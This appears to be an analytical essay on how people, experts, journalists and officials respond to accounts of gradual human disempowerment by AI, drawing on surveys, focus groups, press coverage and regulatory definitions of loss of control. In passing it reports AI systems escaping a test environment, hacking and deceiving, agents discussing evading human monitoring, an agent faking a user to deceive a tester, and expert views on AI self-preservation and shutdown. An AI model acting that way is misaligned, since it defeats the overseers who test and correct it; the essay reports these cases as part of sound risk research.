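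Of about 180 people who attended, 89 answered the survey both before and after. They estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from about 50% to about 70%. The average moved less, from 50.5% to 56.9%, since 54 of the 89 didn't change their answer. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of ten self-described experts, two lowered theirs and none raised it.

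The attendees had chosen to come to a talk with an alarming title, and the speaker helped write the study. No comparison group heard a different talk, and some attendees may have felt they ought to give a higher number afterwards. The rise among newcomers is still striking, because they had also just heard counterarguments. Counterarguments seemed to push estimates down in the AI Impacts poll, but nobody was present there to answer them.

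The survey also shows unusually clearly that people can consider the risk important without thinking it likely. Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but only 57% put the risk at 40% or more. At least a third of the audience therefore wanted to prioritize reducing the risk while thinking that extinction probably wouldn't happen. After the talk, agreement rose to 96%.

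Soares argued that superintelligence would kill everyone. The survey question and the AI Impacts question both combined extinction with permanent disempowerment, so neither shows whether people fear a gradual loss of control more or less than a sudden one.

Wording may matter more than argument. In the disease experiment by Kahneman and Tversky, a change of wording was enough to reverse most people's choice. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether language that makes AI sound human has a similar effect. They gave Americans seven or eight pages of articles about language models or recommendation systems. Some read, for instance, that nobody fully understands how the models "think", and others that nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind them. The analysis covered 815 people.

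The choice of words made little or no difference. When Hou and colleagues combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of 13 outcomes, including whether people expect to lose control of AI. They note that a small effect could still build up if people read such language for years.

A separate group of 97 people read articles that warned of catastrophe, and afterwards had a more negative view of AI's impact on society and less confidence in safety testing. Hou and colleagues measured the strength of the evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect. The factor was about 147,000 for impact on society and 37 for safety testing. The result for loss of control was inconclusive.

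The second and third results are harder to interpret than the first because people answered different questions about safety testing and loss of control before and after reading. But someone can decide that AI is bad for society without becoming any surer that people will lose control of it. A writer's choice between saying the bank's system "decides" and saying it "calculates" probably matters less than what the writer claims will happen to borrowers.

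### Skill loss, rival countries and real incidents

Small focus groups offer a few hints about how people respond to each account. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious played messages about AI risk to conservative and liberal men and women, who recorded their reactions on a dial as they listened. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the claim that "AI is making people dumber" got a weak response. People who used AI didn't think it was making *them* dumber, though they did worry about children. The claim that AI is dehumanising, which Engagious tested as a replacement, did much better, especially with liberals.

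People sounded more open to the skill-erosion account when they talked about themselves at length than they did in the focus groups. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), an interview study, found that many people who felt that AI had made them more capable also feared becoming dependent on it and losing their mental abilities. One called "getting dumb" a big risk. The focus groups were told that the damage was already happening, while the interviewees were often thinking of the future, so people may accept that AI could erode their skills later but resent hearing that it already has.

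In the same interviews, people who felt more able to run their own lives rarely felt that they had more power over society, which is close to the experience of gradual disempowerment. A German actor and support worker described "a feeling of powerlessness" about what AI would do to society. If this is common, telling people that AI makes them weaker as individuals will contradict what many users feel, but a warning that they are jointly losing their say may not.

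Some of the conservative men in the Engagious groups raised the coordination account without prompting from theorists. They worried that if the United States regulated itself, nothing would bind China. Most of these men supported a binding international agreement. Their reasoning matches that of the ten banks, but only a handful of people expressed it, and the same worry can equally lead someone to oppose any regulation.

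Engagious also found that people needed to hear about a real event before they would take catastrophe seriously. In the first round, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which persuaded liberals fairly well but not conservatives. In the second round, it described an incident involving the company Hugging Face, in which an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment, hacked others and behaved deceptively. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious changed other parts of the script at the same time, so the incident may not be the only reason the second script did better. But the first script's failure fits the poor result for expert opinion in the AI Impacts polls.

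Gradual loss of control is hard to illustrate with a vivid example, since no AI escapes and the loss doesn't happen on a single day. The Starbucks Korea campaign, which seven people approved, may be about as vivid as the real examples get. Advocates could also win support for policies without convincing people that a catastrophe is coming. In the first round of Engagious's focus groups, participants supported all six policies tested, whether or not they worried about future catastrophe. Conservatives liked specific measures better than "more regulation", and one liberal woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" Participants gave up nothing by agreeing with a policy, though, so their support may not last if a policy makes loans slower or more expensive.

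### How to compare the four accounts

To compare the accounts fairly, researchers could give everyone the same story about the bank, ending in the tenth year, when no employee can check the system's decisions. Only the last paragraph, which explains why this happened, would differ:

| Account | Explanation at the end of the story |
|---|---|
| Institutional | The bank stopped needing its officers, and later its ordinary borrowers, so it had less reason to serve them. |
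| Selection | Banks that let the system decide grew faster, and most borrowers ended up with those banks. |
| Coordination | Every bank wanted to keep human review, but none could afford to be the only one paying for it. |
| Skill erosion | The officers fell out of practice and the bank trained no new ones, so nobody could judge a loan. |

A fifth group would read the story with no explanation, to show the effect of the story alone. A sixth would read something unrelated, such as AI Impacts' text about music. Each explanation should have several versions, because one bad sentence can make a theme do badly, as the line about the AI therapist nearly did. People who hold each account should check that the versions are fair to it. Krook, for example, does not consider the decline of human autonomy an alignment problem, so the skill-erosion version shouldn't suggest that the bank's system has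 its own goals.

Researchers would then measure the four outcomes separately:

1. **Belief:** participants estimate the chance that, within 20 years, most people will be unable to get an important decision about them reversed. Separate questions cover extinction, a sudden AI takeover and control by a small group.
2. **Compellingness:** they rate how strongly the text supports the claim that people will lose control. This wording should keep a text about music from scoring well.
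3. **Importance:** they rank the problem against others, such as housing costs, health care and climate change.
4. **Action:** they receive $2 and may give any of it to a group that works on the problem, or they may send a message to their representative. Researchers count the money and the messages.

Everyone would also rate their support for each account's remedy: a legal right to a share of automated companies' income, a charge on banks that can't justify a refusal, a rule that all banks must keep human review, and compulsory practice for loan officers. If the coordination text raises support for the human-review rule but not for compulsory practice, readers have understood the explanation. If every text raises support for all four remedies equally, readers have probably just become more worried about AI.

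An open-ended question would help detect misunderstandings. For Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), pollsters recorded 1,087 American adults answering questions aloud, then transcribed and sorted the answers. Participants in the bank experiment could also explain aloud why the staff lost control. Many might say that the owners were greedy, whichever text they had read.

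Half of each group should also read a strong objection and a reply to it, because an account that persuades people only when nobody objects will soon lose support in an election campaign. The objection to the institutional text might be that people would still own the bank, and the objection to the skill-erosion text might be that a diner can judge a meal without being able to cook.

The experiment would have to be large. Suppose 10% of people who read one account send a message to their representative, and 13% of those who read another do. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 1,770 people in each group, or 10,600 for all six groups, nearly as many as Hoes and Gilardi recruited. They would need about 2,700 per group to compare every pair of accounts without raising the risk of a false positive. With groups of 45, as in the AI Impacts poll, they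 could reliably detect only an increase from 10% to about a third.

They should also contact everyone again a month later. In the bank's story, voters take eight years to demand a law, so an effect that fades within a month would be of little use to them.

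## How researchers, officials and political groups respond

People who warn about AI usually have no such experiment to guide them, so they rely on what seems to work. David Krueger reports that people outside the AI safety community usually respond better to the idea of gradual disempowerment than to warnings about "rogue AI".

Krueger often speaks about AI in public and has had many chances to see how people respond to the framing. But Krueger also co-wrote the 2025 paper, did not count anyone's responses, and may mostly hear from people who liked the idea. Wei Dai, who prefers to talk about "human safety problems", agrees that the framing seems to get through to many people better. Both are experienced observers, but they belong to the circles where the term began.

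The AI Impacts polls give this some support, since arguments about human processes did better in them than arguments about dangerous new agents. However, the polls did not test the institutional account.

It is also unclear what people are responding to. Krueger noted that many of them think the term is about lost abilities. Someone who associates it with students who can't write an essay may never have considered whether a government needs taxpayers. So the paper's main argument may not have caught on, even though the phrase has.

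### From the Guardian to CBS News

The press described versions of gradual loss of control before the 2025 paper. Soon after ChatGPT became popular, Scientific American's *AI Is an Existential Threat* presented the danger as more philosophical than apocalyptic, with AI taking over many aspects of people's lives without enslaving them. Eisenpress (2024), in *Gradual AI Disempowerment*, used nearly the same phrase as Kulveit and colleagues a year before they did. That explainer, written for the campaign group Future of Life Institute, is about whether an AI takeover could happen gradually, so it treats gradual loss of control as a kind of takeover.

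When the paper came out, the trade press closely followed the institutional account. The Decoder reported in *Study warns creeping AI development could lead to our gradual disempowerment* that preventing hostile AI would not be enough, because people also have to keep society's basic systems guided by human values.

David Duvenaud brought the idea to a general audience in the Guardian. *Will AI make us obsolete?* (Duvenaud, 2025), the version in the Guardian Weekly of 9 May, begins with the teams at AI companies that study how rogue AI might escape or conspire. It then describes a more mundane way to lose control that "wouldn't require any plots", in which developers build better replacements for people as workers, decision-makers, artists and even friends. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Are humans becoming obsolete?* summarises this as people being quietly outcompeted. The op-ed therefore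 combines the first step of the institutional account with the competition in the selection account. Krueger says the paper also led to an article in the Economist.

A book review in the New Statesman in April 2026 combined the gradual loss of human control with a more sensational story. It described Moltbook, an internet forum where AI agents discussed how to evade human monitoring and founded a religion called "Crustafarianism". Some people suspected that humans had hacked the forum. The review then turned to the livelihoods that AI agents were already destroying, a harm that does not depend on whether the agents meant what they wrote.

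Extinction still got plenty of attention that autumn. On 17 September, Brown (2026) reported in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that people in the industry thought AI could exterminate humanity within the decade. Ten days later, CBS News covered the risks of AI that teaches itself to become smarter in *Will artificial intelligence really kill us all?*

The same broadcaster covered the slow version on 19 October, in CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop*. It introduced the subject through everyday delegation, opening with the new digital assistants from Meta, Google and OpenAI. One researcher called gradual disempowerment "a civilization-scale problem". Jay Chooi, whose company Robocurve evaluates robots in the workplace, put it at the top of a list of worries and said that many people feel powerless because solving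 it would take all of society.

A day later, Landymore (2026) retold the CBS story on the website Futurism under the headline *Experts Warn of Humans Becoming Empty Vessels Controlled by AI*. Most of the examples were about skill erosion and deference: students who let AI do their thinking, colleagues mocked as "meat proxies", and a hiker stranded on a dangerous mountain after following a route planned by AI. Landymore also mentioned companies going out of business because they kept their human staff, an example of the selection account. In the headline, AI controls people, although the article quotes Kulveit's point that no AI system needs to scheme or grab power.

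This coverage shows that editors will publish stories about a gradual loss of control, but they published stories about extinction just as readily. Twenty-one months after the paper appeared, CBS News assumed that its readers had never heard of the idea. As the idea reached wider audiences, the coverage focused less on what institutions need and more on what individuals can still do for themselves.

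### Experts who see a tool and experts who see an agent

People might prefer a story without rogue AI because they doubt that AI systems will ever have goals. Severin Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that their answers formed two clusters: AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent.

Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written papers for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and about 10% replied. They rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Five of the statements had the strongest links to one another:

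| Statement | Share who agreed | Average, safety researchers | Average, academics | Average, industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI systems will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| People can always turn off AI that behaves badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AI | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
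| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The clusters are patterns in the answers, and many experts don't fit neatly into either. The share who agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and the share who agreed that researchers should be concerned about them add up to 120%, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements.

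The three professions also disagree less about AI's drives than one might expect. Safety researchers and academics differ by 0.36 points on whether such drives will emerge, compared with 1.64 on whether people can always turn AI off. The accounts of slow loss concern the second question. The bank, for example, can turn its AI off but can't operate for a week without it.

These averages may be unreliable. The figures for safety researchers are consistent with a group of only about seven people, most of whom came through the Cambridge fellowship where Field did the research. People who care about AI risk may also have been more willing to answer.

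Many respondents did not know the concepts behind the takeover argument. For example, 63% knew at most the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with such ideas, and Field suggests that safety advocates should start by explaining them. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, so teaching the concepts might change fewer minds than the correlation implies.

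None of the nine statements was about institutions, competition between firms or lost skills. The survey therefore can't show whether experts who see AI as a tool would accept a slow loss of control. The accounts themselves show what those experts would have to believe:

| Account | What AI has to do | Does AI need goals of its own? |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional | Replace most of what people contribute | No |
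| Selection among firms | Make firms that delegate more grow faster | No |
| Selection among AI systems | Behave in ways that help it spread | No, though such goals would help |
| Christiano's influence-seeking systems | Perform well in order to gain influence | Yes |
| Coordination | Tempt each party to delegate more than all of them would like | No |
| Skill erosion | Do a task well enough that people stop practising it | No |
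| Measurement | Pursue a number that leaves out what matters | No |

Kulveit and colleagues likewise say that their argument needs no "coordinated power-seeking". The institutional account does, however, require AI that can replace people almost everywhere. In Field's survey, 42% of experts thought that artificial general intelligence, which Field defined as AI that does science better than the best human scientists, was too far away to worry about. An expert who thinks this can reject the institutional account without discussing AI's goals. The accounts based on skill erosion and bad metrics depend on much less capable AI, so sceptics should find them easiest to accept, but they also least clearly lead to a permanent loss of control.

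### Specialists who change the subject

Experts who already take catastrophic risk seriously may resist the slow version for other reasons. Jan Kulveit has described a "flinch" when specialists discuss it, where they turn from the argument to a topic they know. An alignment researcher who is told about the bank might start discussing how its system could deceive the engineers, and a foreign-policy expert might ask what Chinese banks would do.

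The view that specialists evade the argument about gradual loss of control is an impression from conversations, and changing the subject isn't always evasion. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson moves from gradual disempowerment to misaligned AI and concentrated power, but he gives a reason for each step. Researchers could test for evasion by asking specialists to restate the argument before answering it. Those who restated it accurately and still preferred another topic would probably have a reason.

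Another, less suspicious explanation is that a paper about wages, taxes and art gives machine-learning researchers little to test experimentally. Field cites Vael Gates's 2022 interviews with around 100 AI experts, which found that machine-learning researchers preferred technical material by people in their own field to philosophical material.

Kulveit also thinks AI companies have reasons to avoid the argument. A company can treat a deceptive model as an engineering problem, fix it and sell the result. Companies would find it much harder to accept that a product could help disempower people by doing exactly what each customer asked, because the remedy might be to sell less of it or pay more tax.

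The companies' published safety policies are consistent with this. According to Chin and colleagues, Meta's policy on loss of control covers whether a model can do AI research by itself or tell when people are testing it. xAI's policy measures tendencies such as deception and sycophancy. Neither approach would show how many banks had stopped employing loan officers. The omission may not be deliberate, since a developer can test its own model but can't easily survey its customers' staffing.

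People at AI companies have also taken notice of the idea. A friend told Krueger that *Gradual Disempowerment* was the most discussed paper at Google DeepMind in 2025, though Krueger advises treating this claim with some skepticism. Even if it is true, the discussion may not have changed what the company builds.

### Left, right, economists and churches

Krueger suggests that different versions of the argument suit different listeners. For some people on the left, it can build on their view that capitalism treats workers as disposable. People on the right often fear governments more, and the argument applies to governments too. By the same reasoning, a version about incentives should appeal to economists, and one about human dignity should appeal to religious readers.

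All of this is conjecture. No published study seems to have tested which account each group finds convincing, and statements by politicians and voters only partly fit the scheme.

The left has behaved roughly as predicted. In October 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders's staff warned in a report that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years, and blamed large companies and their billionaire owners. But Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, had made a similar complaint a month earlier, when he told a conference of national conservatives that AI was working against ordinary workers and in favour of a rich and powerful elite. And in the Engagious focus groups, it was a liberal who asked who was regulating the regulators.

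In September 2026, majorities of both Republicans and Democrats told pollsters that AI was developing too fast, though possibly for different reasons. A Republican who fears government surveillance would have given the same answer as a Democrat who fears losing his job.

Economists have engaged with the parts of the argument that they can model, such as wages under automation and the decline of shared knowledge, but not all of them agree with it. Tyler Cowen, for example, understands incentives well and still assumes that owners will stay in control. Familiar vocabulary makes the argument easier for economists to examine, and some will then reject it.

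Religious leaders have described AI in terms similar to several of the accounts. *Antiqua et nova*, a Vatican document of January 2025, warns that AI can "deskill" workers and that a few companies hold too much power over it. In May 2025 the new pope, Leo XIV, told the cardinals that AI posed new challenges for human dignity, justice and labour. These statements show how Catholic leaders think, but they aren't evidence of what persuades churchgoers. The claim that AI is dehumanising, which is close to an argument from dignity, did especially well with liberals when Engagious tested it.

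A statement from October 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. The signatories included Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, who had served in Democratic administrations. The introduction listed "human economic obsolescence and disempowerment" first among the concerns and extinction last. The drafters evidently thought that a broad appeal should include the slow dangers. But people could sign for different reasons because the list was long, so the signatures don't show which concerns persuaded Bannon or Rice.

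People who agree on the danger may also disagree about remedies. One reader who replied to Krueger shares the fear that governments and companies don't care about ordinary people, and judges every measure by whether it spreads power or concentrates it. The reader therefore doesn't object to people stealing the weights of advanced models, which most people who fear a takeover would consider a disaster.

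### What official documents mean by loss of control

Officials and AI companies use "loss of control" for something narrower than what these accounts describe. Chin and colleagues found that the phrase usually refers to people being unable to constrain what an AI system does, and seldom to people losing control of what they ultimately care about, such as a reliable supply of food.

They count the 2026 International AI Safety Report, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, among the sources that use the narrower meaning. In that review, loss of control means AI systems operate outside human control. The bank's system wouldn't qualify, because it follows its instructions and its engineers can retrain it.

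The 2025 edition's distinction between "active" and "passive" loss of control fits the bank better. Loss of control was active when AI systems undermined human control. It was passive when people delegated important decisions to systems too opaque, complicated or fast to oversee, or stopped overseeing them out of trust. The bank's officers lost control in both passive ways. The 2026 edition also discusses slower harms, but it puts effects on jobs and human autonomy in a separate group of "systemic" risks. Skill erosion and lost wages therefore appear under other headings, while the claim that institutions might stop serving people they no longer need has no obvious place.

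The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, names loss of control as one of four risks that developers of the most powerful models must always assess. It defines this as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It lists deception, self-replication and power-seeking among the possible causes.

Whether the bank's case fits this definition depends on whose control counts. The bank's staff can't reliably direct the system, because they can't tell whether it has followed an instruction. But the code applies to the company that developed the underlying model, which can still direct, modify and shut down that model. The company could therefore complete its assessment honestly and find no loss of control. The code does mention concentration of power as an example of other risks a developer might consider, and a regulator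 could use that example to raise the slow loss of control.

The EU's AI Act classes AI that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk. It requires human oversight of these systems, and the overseers must be aware that people tend to rely too much on a system's output. This could help individual applicants. But the requirement applies to each system separately, so every bank in Europe could meet it while humans lost control of lending as a whole.

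The definition of loss of control determines what officials look for. If they test for deception and resistance to shutdown before a model's release, the bank's system would pass, and they would report no loss of control even in the year the last loan officer left.

Widening the definition would cause other problems, since the broad one that Chin and colleagues propose also covers missing a train. Officials could instead keep "loss of control" for AI systems that escape constraint and add a second category. That category could draw on a 2024 paper by Bales, which Chin and colleagues mention. The paper separates three ways in which an AI takeover could disempower people: AI systems exercise power over them, undermine their power to get what they want, or play the key role in determining humanity's future. The second could happen to the bank's borrowers without anyone losing control of a model.

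### Whether the slow story is too comfortable

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, worries that people will use gradual disempowerment to avoid the more frightening question of an AI takeover. Someone uncomfortable with the idea of a takeover could work on the slow version and still count as part of the AI safety coalition when it suited them.

Ngo's main example is a 2019 Vox article about Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like*. The headline was "AI disaster won't look like the Terminator. It'll be creepier." The article described Christiano's first scenario as one of human irrelevance, not exactly extinction. Carl Shulman complained that readers would think no robot armies seize control in these scenarios, when AI systems do end up with military power that humanity can't overcome. He thought Christiano's own phrasing was partly to blame.

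Christiano accepted some of this. The Vox article had explained "influence" as influence over other people, such as a founder's power to persuade investors, but he had meant it to include control of the military. He agreed that there had been a miscommunication about how the story ends, and said he expected a robot takeover shortly after the events he described.

Ngo suspects that Christiano and Vox both wanted to distance themselves from the sudden takeovers described by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on AI risk. Christiano himself said he emphasized the period when people could still have changed course because it is far too late by the time robots are killing people. He didn't know whether Vox's narrative caused its misreading or resulted from it. The case shows that a slow story can lose its takeover when others retell it, but it doesn't show that anyone left the takeover out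 for comfort. Retelling can also add a takeover, as Landymore's headline did.

Kulveit replied that Ngo's worry mostly did not match his experience so far. He argued that gradual disempowerment is not an especially convenient excuse for doing routine work at an AI company, since it implies that making the company's products obedient isn't enough. He added that if people avoided the term, they would have to invent another name for the same process or stop thinking about it. He and his colleagues already promote their research under the drier label "Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria", although the better-known phrase would often have been easier to use.

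Ngo answered that gradual disempowerment only has to be a more convenient idea than AI takeover for people to prefer it. Ngo expects the misuse to come later, since most people who work on gradual disempowerment now are sincere and already accept the risk of takeover. That makes the warning hard to check now. Ngo would keep the term for the specific danger, avoid using it as a label for a group of people, and build a research field around empowering humans, which could address both risks.

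Gus Skorburg set out the strongest case for expecting an AI takeover in one essay and then argued against it in a second. In *Will AI Harm Us?*, Skorburg (2026) thinks takeover is unlikely for now because AI agents are far more capable than they are reliable. Waymo, by contrast, put reliability first, perfecting its driverless cars on the sunny street grid of suburban Phoenix before sending them anywhere harder. Skorburg expects that making agents reliable will mostly mean reorganizing human work around them, and worries about this gradual change more than about an AI rebellion.

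Skorburg has therefore answered the question that Ngo fears is being dodged, though the answer may be too reassuring. An agent can cause alarm without being reliable, as when one created a fake user to deceive a programmer during a British safety test. Skorburg also expects the gap between capability and reliability to close eventually, and anyone who set takeover aside because of that gap would then have to reconsider it.
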